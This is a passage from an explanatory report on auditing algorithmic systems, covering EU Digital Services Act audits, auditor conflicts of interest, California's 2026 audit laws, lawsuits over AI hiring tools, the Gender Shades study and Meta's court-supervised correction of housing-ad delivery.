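On YouTube, EY changed the settings and compared the recommendations before and after, but did not report how much they differed. On Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence to establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues point out that auditors who admitted such limits gave more negative opinions, while those who made vaguer claims gave positive ones. This gives platforms a reason to prefer a less candid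 auditor.

The checks on advertising to children were similar. Platforms must not show adverts based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but published no error rate. For Facebook, EY accepted the age users gave at sign-up, which a child can easily change.

In its report on YouTube, EY also states that it gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in audits by KPMG and Deloitte, and considers them a surrender. In the second round, auditors gave no negative opinions on recommender systems, but they often wanted platforms to explain more clearly how much weight each factor carries.

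Solarova and colleagues recommend simulated users instead. For example, an auditor could create 200 accounts, have them all watch the same dieting videos, and then switch half to the feed without profiling. If the switched accounts still got unusually many dieting videos, the option would not be working. Repeating the test every month would also address KPMG's difficulty with TikTok, because recommender systems change constantly.

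### Has the risk fallen?

Checking that a platform has a procedure for assessing risk is much easier than checking that the risk has fallen. When EY audited YouTube, it inspected the criteria that YouTube used to score the likelihood and severity of each risk. Holznagel could not tell from the audit report whether EY had questioned those criteria or made its own estimates. Albert found that at least three first-round audits recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, rather than naming a feature that should have had one.

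The delegated regulation requires auditors to analyse whether a platform's measures are effective, but most of its detailed instructions concern how the platform did its assessment. This encourages auditors to focus on procedure.

An audit that only checks whether a platform has listed a risk could miss gaps in how the platform assessed it. X's 2026 risk assessment, for example, acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as something people make elsewhere and bring to the platform. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, produced such images.

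Counting a platform's actions doesn't solve the problem either. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. An auditor could verify that number, but Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether TikTok labelled all the AI-generated videos on the platform. The labelled videos would be about 95 per cent of the total if there were 80 million, but only about a quarter if there were 300 million.

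Sekwenz and colleagues propose that auditors sample content themselves, both before moderation, to see what people try to post, and afterwards, to see what gets through. Suppose an auditor finds illegal hate speech in 60 of 10,000 randomly chosen video views one year and in 40 of 10,000 the next. The fall is just statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. It would be good evidence that users saw less hate speech, but showing that the platform's measures caused the fall would probably take a randomised trial, as with the CV tool.

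Reviewers disagree about whether platforms are making progress. KPMG concludes that platforms' risk frameworks matured in 2025. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, written with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, finds "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate. Both could be right, because KPMG summarised auditors' opinions, which mostly concern procedures, while EPD read what the platforms wrote about the risks themselves. In *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), EDRi considers the assessments unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their current form.

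### The case for the auditors

Auditors can reply that the law gives them an almost impossible task. It requires a high level of assurance but sets no benchmark for an "effective" measure against, say, disinformation. Zornetta finds few precedents for applying such a strict standard to this kind of corporate system, and some commentators wanted the Commission to require only limited assurance. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, left the interpretation of ambiguous terms to Meta. If accountants set the legal standard themselves, they could get it wrong, and different firms might set different standards.

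Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective if auditors interpreted the law, but thinks a range of views would help to settle what the law means. If auditors adopt a platform's own definitions, they check only whether the platform follows its own rules. The critics have the better argument, because FTI applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions and explained its benchmark. The Commission could make interpreting the law easier by publishing more benchmarks, as it did for the protection of minors.

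Procedural audits are still useful because they make a platform write down who decides what, which gives a regulator something to inspect. They also show how platforms interpret the law. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. EY's audit showed that Facebook starts suspending users at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block.

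### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 lets researchers who aren't paid by the platform study the same risks. They can ask for data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyse. Since 29 October 2025, researchers at recognised institutions who are studying systemic risks have also been able to apply for non-public data, subject to approval by a national regulator. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Compact expects the new rules to affect the 2025–26 audits.

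Some auditors had already given positive opinions on access to non-public data, although KPMG reported that nobody had requested any during the audit period. The auditors could check that a platform had a form and a policy, but not whether a researcher would get the data.

Outside researchers and the Commission have found problems that the paid auditors missed or did not judge. The table compares first-round audits with evidence that Zornetta, Holznagel, Solarova and colleagues, and Scott and Jahangir report.

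| Subject | Paid audit | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| X: researchers' access to public data | FTI found X compliant | The Commission had issued preliminary charges that X denied access |
| Facebook and Instagram: feed without profiling | EY raised no problem | Campaigners found that the user's choice did not last |
| TikTok: recommendations | KPMG lacked evidence that settings worked all year | Researchers' accounts that had never commented got the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of videos |
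| AliExpress: risk from illegal products | KPMG gave no opinion on the main risk duties | The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million |

These cases are not a representative sample, since critics look for disagreements. The Commission may also change its preliminary findings after a company replies. But the campaigners needed only an account to discover that Facebook's setting did not last, whereas EY had a right to all the relevant data.

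The Commission's fines under the Act total €870 million, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). The first was a €120 million fine for X in December 2025 for transparency failures, including an archive of adverts that lacked essential data. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports. The Commission also fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million. Temu had not published an audit by December 2025, a year and a half after it joined the list. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had also broken the Act.

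## Who pays the auditor and who is liable

The Digital Services Act lets platforms choose and pay their own auditors, so X could replace the auditor that had found it in breach of nine duties. Companies that sell or use hiring tools usually choose and pay their auditors too, and they also decide which system the auditor examines. An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client. According to *Outsider Oversight*, there are clear precedents in other industries for auditors being compromised in this way.

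A client that chooses which audit to publish can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the CV tool's true impact ratio for women is slightly below 0.8 and, because samples differ, each honest audit has a one in four chance of reporting a ratio above 0.8. A seller that commissions five independent audits and publishes only the best has a 76 per cent chance of publishing a ratio above 0.8.

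### What auditors say about their clients

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people involved in AI auditing, interviewed ten leaders in the field and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had worked on an audit, and most of the rest were researchers and advocates.

Four-fifths of the auditors surveyed had recommended changes that the client did not make. Asked what they lacked, 65 per cent of 43 auditors named a commitment from the client to fix problems by a set time, and 53 per cent named the power to require changes before launch. Only four of the 43 supplied a link to any audit results, and several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing results. HireVue was criticised for misrepresenting the results of ORCAA's audit and for restricting access to the report with a non-disclosure agreement.

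Respondents also ranked 13 possible regulations. They put a law requiring audits first, then a duty to tell people when software makes decisions about them, then a system for reporting harm. Accrediting auditors ranked in the bottom three, though Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend considering it. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether the law should define exactly what an audit involves. Some feared that a loose definition would attract dishonest firms, and others that a strict one would be too narrow.

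New York City's hiring law requires little more than impact ratios and is vague about who may calculate them. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, the law's first six months. Some prepared companies for audits, some carried out audits, some advised on reducing bias, and some certified that another auditor had done the job properly. Several offered more than one of these services, and two said that advice on responsible AI paid better than audits.

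The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor who gives advice is still independent. One said working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Two others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Some early audits involved no outsider, because employers argued that another of their own departments was independent.

Auditors also depended on the tool's seller for data, although the law placed no duty on sellers. One auditor called the seller the only adversary in the process. The same auditor said the official guidance hardly mentioned how to choose the data, and added, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A client with no records of applicants' sex had assumed that half were women, because women make up about half of the US population.

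These are auditors' own accounts, and the large consultancies did not take part because they were not yet doing audits under the law. But both studies found that auditors have little power over an unwilling client, and a certificate of competence would not give them more.

### Remedies from financial auditing

Accountants already needed licences at the time of the Enron scandal, but this did not prevent it. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the energy company's accounts shortly before it collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

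Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors of listed companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms and re-examines some of their audits. In 2023 its inspectors found that about 46 per cent of the audits they checked lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors pick riskier audits more often. The finding still shows why accreditation needs to come with inspections. Groves and colleagues suggest a similar board for AI auditors.

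Banning auditors from consulting would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but it could put small AI audit firms out of business if they earn most of their money from consulting. An easier rule would forbid auditors from assessing anything they helped build.

Rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one client. The US makes the lead partner on an audit step down after five years, while the EU makes most listed companies change firms after ten, with extensions allowed in some cases. A new auditor may notice what the old one had stopped questioning, but starts with less knowledge of the company. Rotation also gives the client a regular chance to pick someone more lenient.

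Having a regulator assign the auditor addresses the conflict more directly. Financial regulators rarely do this, so the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial there. Factories normally hired their own auditors, but the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone.

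A city could use the same approach for hiring tools by collecting fees from employers, assigning auditors and repeating one audit in ten. This would take more staff time than the other remedies. It would also work less well than in Gujarat if the seller could still choose the data for the audit, because engineers in Gujarat can measure a chimney's smoke without the factory's records.

A public register can list auditors, audits or both. A list of auditors helps buyers check who is qualified and lets the public report misconduct. Groves and colleagues recommend a list of audits. If companies had to register each audit before it began, this list would make it harder for them to hide bad results and publish only a good one.

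Uninvited auditors have no client to please, but they risk legal trouble. In 2019 the Financial Times reported accounting fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company whose accounts EY had approved for years. Germany's financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against the journalists. A year later Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing. In the US, a federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that research into online discrimination does not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the threat remained because courts were divided. Legal protection for uninvited audits would cost little and would not require companies to cooperate, but it would not give outsiders access to internal records.

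### California's new audit laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on independent AI audits. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a register of auditors. Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires any company to have an audit.

| Remedy | What the California laws do |
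|---|---|
| Accreditation | The state must publish criteria for expert auditors by 2028 |
| Rotation | No rule |
| Limits on other paid work | Auditors cannot assess their own work, but there is no general ban on consulting |
| Assignment by a regulator | The company chooses and pays, but payments to designated experts cannot depend on the result |
| Public register | It lists auditors from 2029, but not their audits |
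| Protection for uninvited auditors | No rule, though an audit firm's employees can report its misconduct |

From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They must give the client a report that describes any gaps in the evidence or access, and keep the supporting documents for ten years. They cannot look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule.

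Accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead, which may help the big accounting firms expand into this market. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicted that traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital would shape the field. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own system before national and international standards were ready.

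Legislators have been more willing to require audits for other risks. Another new California law requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). In July, Illinois passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of major developers of advanced AI (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Neither law requires a bias audit of the CV tool.

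### Discrimination law in the states

State discrimination law can still make an employer liable for what a hiring tool does. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a law that prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss a worker (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Tobey and colleagues explain that if an employer relies mainly on software, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer must notify the worker. The law does not cover hiring, so the warehouse operator could still reject an applicant based only on a score, but could not fire a worker that way.

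Besides its ban on discriminatory AI, Illinois prohibits employers from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. It also requires employers to tell employees that they use AI for employment decisions. Cunningham and Witt report that the state postponed its detailed rules on these notices in June 2026, so employers have little official guidance on how to give them.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. Legislators delayed it until June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a weaker, narrower law that relies on notices, explanations and human review. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

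In September 2025, as part of the federal retreat from disparate impact, the EEOC planned to close pending complaints based only on that theory. Workers could still sue, but without evidence from a federal investigation. A December 2025 executive order also criticised Colorado's original law and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Can applicants sue the seller?

US employment law mainly regulates employers, but a biased tool can affect applicants at hundreds of companies. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used the same hiring platform. About 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the platform had recommended every racial group at the same rate. Suing the seller once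 would be more efficient than suing 150 employers.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether applicants can do this. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in a California federal court in 2023.

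Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 the judge ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to its software the job of rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley, which it would be less likely to do today.

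In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim as a group, a preliminary step that Workday could challenge later. The court had not decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. The age claim rests on a different statute from the one in the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact.

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, argue that Eightfold's ratings of candidates are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They do not allege discrimination. If the ratings are consumer reports, applicants must be able to see their reports and dispute errors, and employers must get applicants' permission before obtaining a report and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it.

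The main legal question is whether Eightfold compiles information about people for employers or merely provides software that employers run on their own data. Eightfold says it uses information from candidates and its customers and does not collect data from social media. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 that the Act could cover such scores, but withdrew that guidance in 2025.

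Both cases were then at an early stage, and neither had established that a seller broke the law. The Eightfold case could still be expensive, because the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, even if the person lost nothing. A successful case on behalf of a million applicants would therefore cost at least $100 million. The "pass" that Eightfold received from BABL AI in March 2026 would not help much, because equal ratings for men and women do not show that applicants could see or correct their ratings.

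### Does liability encourage testing?

Some companies avoid testing because they fear creating evidence against themselves. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the audit firm Parity, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many legal teams felt safer not knowing how much their companies' models discriminated. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability".

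Ignorance is a poor defence against a disparate impact claim, because the plaintiff does not have to prove that the employer knew about the disparity. Once a lawsuit begins, the plaintiff's experts can calculate selection rates from the employer's records. Ignorance is more useful against a claim of intentional discrimination. If courts accept the Justice Department's view that liability should depend on an employer's likely intent, companies will have more reason not to audit for bias.

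State rules can make testing more attractive to employers. California's 2025 regulations let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. Connecticut's new law is similar and does not accept the use of an automated tool as a defence. Under rules like these, an employer that finds and corrects a gap is better off than one that never tested, but one that ignores a gap it found may be worse off than either.

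The chance of a lawsuit also affects whether testing and correction are worth the money. Suppose the warehouse operator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its tool has a serious gap, and a 10 per cent chance that such a gap would lead to a $5 million lawsuit. Its expected loss is $100,000, so spending $60,000 on testing and correction is worthwhile if that would remove the risk. If weaker enforcement reduces the chance of a lawsuit to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to $50,000, which is less than the $60,000 needed to remove it.

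Companies can also have their lawyers commission the test, which may keep the results confidential. But a company generally can't use favourable results in its defence while withholding the rest. This arrangement may lead to more testing, but the public will seldom see the results.

The strongest incentive for companies to get audited would be protection from lawsuits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have given certified AI systems immunity from claims for personal injury and property damage. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Both the state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of consumer lawyers opposed the bill. Immunity would have encouraged companies to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

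Under the version that passed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court can therefore give a rigorous audit more weight than a superficial one. If courts can tell the difference, a company that expects to be sued has a reason to hire a stricter auditor.

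## Whether audits change systems and reduce harm

Even a strict audit helps job applicants only if somebody acts on it. If the auditor finds that a CV-screening tool disadvantages women, the seller or the employer must change something, the change must survive later updates, and more women must get jobs as a result. If each of these four steps, counting the detection of the bias, succeeded 60 per cent of the time, only about one audit in eight would help anyone.

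Kun treats updating the AI system as the last stage of accountability, after the judgement and any punishment, and observes that discussions of accountability usually leave it out. Research on audits is also uneven in what it covers.

| Step | What would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a disparity | A test that others can repeat | Plenty, including the COMPAS and Barcelona audits |
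| Prompt a change | The same test before and after, with a comparison group | Some, mainly on face analysis and Facebook's adverts |
| Keep the change in use | Repeated tests over several years | Little |
| Improve people's outcomes | Jobs, homes, benefits or arrests, compared with what would have happened anyway | Almost none |

Audits often fail to change systems because clients don't act on them. In the 2022 survey, four-fifths of the auditors had recommended changes that the client did not make. Amsterdam did correct a bias in its system, but the system was biased in the opposite direction during the live pilot. Comparing a system before and after an audit can also mislead. At Barcelona's employment agency, the gap between men and women narrowed over five years without any documented effort to reduce it. If an audit had taken place at the start, people could easily have credited it with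 the improvement.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known evidence that an audit changed a product concerns software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments because existing test sets were less balanced and showed mostly lighter-skinned people.

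The products were right 88 to 94 per cent of the time overall. But darker-skinned women, who made up 21 per cent of the photographs, accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of each product's errors. Error rates were 0.7 to 12 per cent for darker-skinned men and 1.7 to 7.1 per cent for lighter-skinned women.

The companies received the results in December 2017, and the researchers named them publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, while Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

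| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 0.0 | 6.6 |

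Publicity probably caused some of this improvement. The error rate fell most for the group that the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates. Naming several competitors at once may also have helped, because a company that did nothing would have looked worse than its rivals.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody tested their products in 2017. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. Kairos was also a poor control, since the researchers chose it partly because it had publicly responded to *Gender Shades*. A more convincing experiment would have tested all five companies' products in 2017, publicly named three of the companies chosen at random, and then tested all five again.

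The repeat test was still worthwhile because companies' own figures can be flattering. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while outsiders measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only guesses with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent.

### Why better face recognition may not reduce harm

A product that guesses sex correctly may still be bad at recognising individuals. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. When the algorithms judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match is more serious than a wrong guess about sex if the police use it to find a suspect.

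Greater accuracy can also encourage greater use. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches a year for Black suspects and 2 per cent produce a false match, affecting 20 people. If the error rate halves and the police respond by running 4,000 searches, the number rises to 40. Even a system that makes no mistakes could help a government track protesters. In an effort to improve accuracy, IBM built a more diverse training set from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

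The larger change came in June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. Campaigners and politicians had cited *Gender Shades* in letters to companies and federal agencies, so the audit may have contributed. These decisions could have protected more people than the updates did, but neither *Gender Shades* nor its follow-up measured arrests or any other effect on people's lives.

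Twitter also withdrew a system instead of repairing it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outside researchers and Twitter's own team found that its photo-cropping software was more likely to keep white faces in the picture, and that the company stopped using it for most image previews. Withdrawing a system prevents an update from bringing the bias back.

### Which audits led to action

Birhane and colleagues looked for consequences of this kind across the field. They gathered 341 academic papers by going through the proceedings of seven conferences and searching two computing libraries for words such as "audit" and "fairness". Outside academia, they selected prominent law firms, consultancies, news organisations, campaign groups and public agencies, then read their reports and any news about what followed.

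Journalists had the most visible effects. For example, reporting on an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants contributed to its abolition. Campaigners and their lawyers were also effective. Foxglove's legal challenges helped to overturn the exam grades that an algorithm had set for British school-leavers in 2020, and to stop the use of another algorithm that sorted visa applications.

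Academic audits seldom had quick results, though some were influential years later. One led to the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that researchers had used to train image software. Birhane and colleagues mostly could not tell whether anything had changed after audits by consultancies. HireVue did stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

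The successful audits tended to name a particular system and recommend specific changes to its owner. Journalists and regulators can follow up on a recommendation that a named company stop deducting points for employment gaps, whereas a general finding of "disparities in automated hiring" is easy to ignore. The successful auditors also put effort into identifying the people harmed, working with them and publicising the results. Birhane and colleagues thought these choices mattered more than whether the audit was internal or external, or took place before or after launch.

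This is useful advice, but the review cannot show how often audits succeed. It covered prominent organisations, which may be prominent because of their successes, and it counted press coverage as one form of impact. Companies seldom publish internal audits, so the review would have missed most of the faults they fixed quietly. Journalists may also choose the worst scandals, which politicians would have found hard to ignore whoever exposed them.

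### Facebook's housing adverts

The most detailed record of what happens after an audit concerns Facebook's adverts. An advertiser chooses a target audience, but Facebook's software decides which members of that audience see the advert. Researchers ran pairs of adverts with identical targeting and found that the people who saw them still differed by sex and race. Later studies found similar patterns in adverts for jobs and education.

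Facebook settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019, but a later audit found that its tools for reaching people similar to an advertiser's customers were still biased. In June 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a case brought by the US Justice Department, which alleged that Meta's software violated the Fair Housing Act by using characteristics such as sex and race to decide who saw housing adverts. Meta agreed to abandon one of the tools and build a "Variance Reduction System", under court supervision until 27 June 2026.

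Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. For each advert, Meta estimates what share of all the adverts shown to the eligible audience went to each group over the previous 30 days. It compares this with the group's share of the views of the advert in question:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|

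If women make up 55 per cent of the eligible audience but get 70 per cent of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15), or 15 per cent. Meta's system would then bid more to show the advert to men, or less to show it to women. Meta infers users' race from their surnames and postcodes.

The settlement set a target for the share of housing adverts that must stay within a variance of 5 or 10 per cent. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks Meta's reports every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024 and gives these results for adverts with more than 1,000 views:

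| Measure | Target share of adverts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four of the slightly lower targets for adverts with at least 300 views. Guidehouse recalculated every figure and matched Meta's results exactly. However, it used totals supplied by Meta and ran no adverts of its own, so it could confirm Meta's arithmetic more easily than the underlying counts.

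### An outside test of the remedy

Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of adverts, running the same advert once with the system and once without it in each pair. They switched the system on by labelling adverts for other things, such as golf or a hair product, as housing adverts. Without the system, variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by sex was already low in most cases.

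These results probably make the system look slightly better than it is. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the adverts the system had corrected. The adverts' results were bound to be fairly close to this estimate because it was calculated from them.

On average, the correction also reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.8 per cent and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12 per cent. In four of six tests of the hair product advert, Meta's system narrowed the gap partly by showing the advert less often to both of the groups compared. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advert's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so fairness did not require the loss of reach.

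The settlement counts views rather than people, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. It also counts every advert equally, however large its audience. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that a platform could exempt the largest 19 per cent of adverts from the race target and so leave out 79 per cent of all views. They did not find that Meta had done either.

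Their most revealing result concerns adverts for jobs and credit. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to both, but without the settlement's targets. The researchers ran the hair product advert under each label:

| Label | Share of views that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None, so no correction | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The same company apparently corrected the bias much more thoroughly where a court could enforce a numerical requirement. The evidence comes from only one advert, repeated on three audiences, but it suggests that the audits that exposed the problem would have achieved much less without the lawsuit.

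Neither Guidehouse nor Imana and colleagues measured whether anyone found a home. A more balanced audience for housing adverts may make access to housing more balanced, but people also find homes through agents, friends and other websites, and landlords can still turn applicants away. Anyone could at least buy a few pairs of adverts to check whether the correction has continued since court supervision ended.

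### Job adverts in Europe

After the Global Witness tests described earlier, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Facebook's delivery of job adverts in February 2025, and France's equality regulator did the same in October. In France, Facebook had shown adverts for preschool teachers almost entirely to women. Napolitano reports that women made up only 6 per cent of the people who saw adverts for mechanics.

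Meta rejected the French decision. It argued that its software simply tries to reach the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand would advertise in a sports magazine.

This argument has some merit. If fewer women than men click on adverts for mechanics, an evenly divided audience will cost the employer more per applicant, as the American experiment suggests. But a brand that advertises in a gardening magazine chooses the magazine, and any gardener can buy a copy. These advertisers had not asked for an audience of men, and a woman who wanted to be a mechanic would not know that the advert existed. The software also infers interest from past behaviour, so it can preserve an existing imbalance in an occupation.

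The two rulings show that an uninvited audit can persuade a public body that a company has broken the law. Global Witness could run the same adverts again to find out whether the rulings change who sees them.

### Comparing places with and without audits

None of the studies described so far compares outcomes for people under an audit requirement with outcomes for similar people without one. The research on New York City's law is the most relevant, but it mostly examines which employers published audits and what the reports contained, not who got hired.

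Researchers could make the comparison if several cities or states adopted audit laws at different times. Suppose city A's law takes effect in 2028 and city B's in 2030. Researchers would record the gap between men's and women's interview rates in both cities from about 2025. The table shows what they might find, in percentage points:

| | Gap before 2028 | Gap in 2028–29 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
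| City A, with an audit law | 4.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| City B, without one yet | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

City B's change is an estimate of how much city A would have changed without the law, perhaps because the software improved everywhere. The law's estimated effect is therefore −1.5 − (−0.5), or a reduction of 1 percentage point. When city B's law takes effect in 2030, researchers can compare it with a third city that has not yet acted. If the gap shrinks again, the result in city A is less likely to have been a coincidence.

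The method assumes that, without the audit law, the gaps in the two cities would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the gaps moved together before 2028, but cannot be sure they would have continued to. A new discrimination law in city A, for example, could produce the same numbers as an effective audit law. Large employers might also respond to the audit law by fixing their tools nationwide, which would reduce the gap in city B too and make the law look less effective than it was.

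Researchers would have to include every employer in each city, because studying only those that publish audits or obey the law would bias the result. Some employers will respond to an audit law by abandoning their software, and a study that left them out would miss whether their applicants ended up better or worse off. If hardly any employer complies, as may have happened in New York, the study would measure the effect of a law that nobody enforces, and researchers would learn little about the effect of audits.

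The sample would have to be large. If researchers sent fictitious applications, as Kline and colleagues did, and a quarter got a reply, they would need more than 900,000 independent applications to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point change in a gap between two groups. That is about 11 times as many as that study sent. Sending matched applications to the same jobs would reduce the number, but real applicants' records would be a better source. A company that sells hiring software in many cities already holds these records, and researchers can sometimes get access, as the Stanford study of four million applications shows.

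A regulator could test more clearly whether audits reduce harm by choosing at random which employers to audit first. Employers still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and the arrangement would be reasonably fair because all of them would eventually be audited. The pollution trial in Gujarat shows that such experiments are possible, and factories with the more independent auditors did cut their pollution. However, that trial compared two kinds of audit, rather than audits with no audits. Reducing factory pollution is also easier than agreeing on what makes a shortlist of job candidates fair.

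### False assurance or useful evidence

Some critics think audits can do harm by making a bad system look safe. Birhane and colleagues cite research on "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to conceal problems. An employer reassured by an audit may stop checking its recruiters' decisions, and a regulator may investigate other companies instead.

A pass is less informative when sellers can choose which audit to publish. Suppose a fifth of hiring tools have a serious gap, and an honest audit passes a quarter of those tools and 95 per cent of the others. A tool that passes then has about a 6 per cent chance of a serious gap, down from 20 per cent before the audit. Now suppose every seller commissions five audits and publishes only the best. About three-quarters of the bad tools and nearly all the good ones will get a pass, so the chance of a serious gap in a tool that passes is 16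 per cent. The buyer sees the same certificate in both cases.

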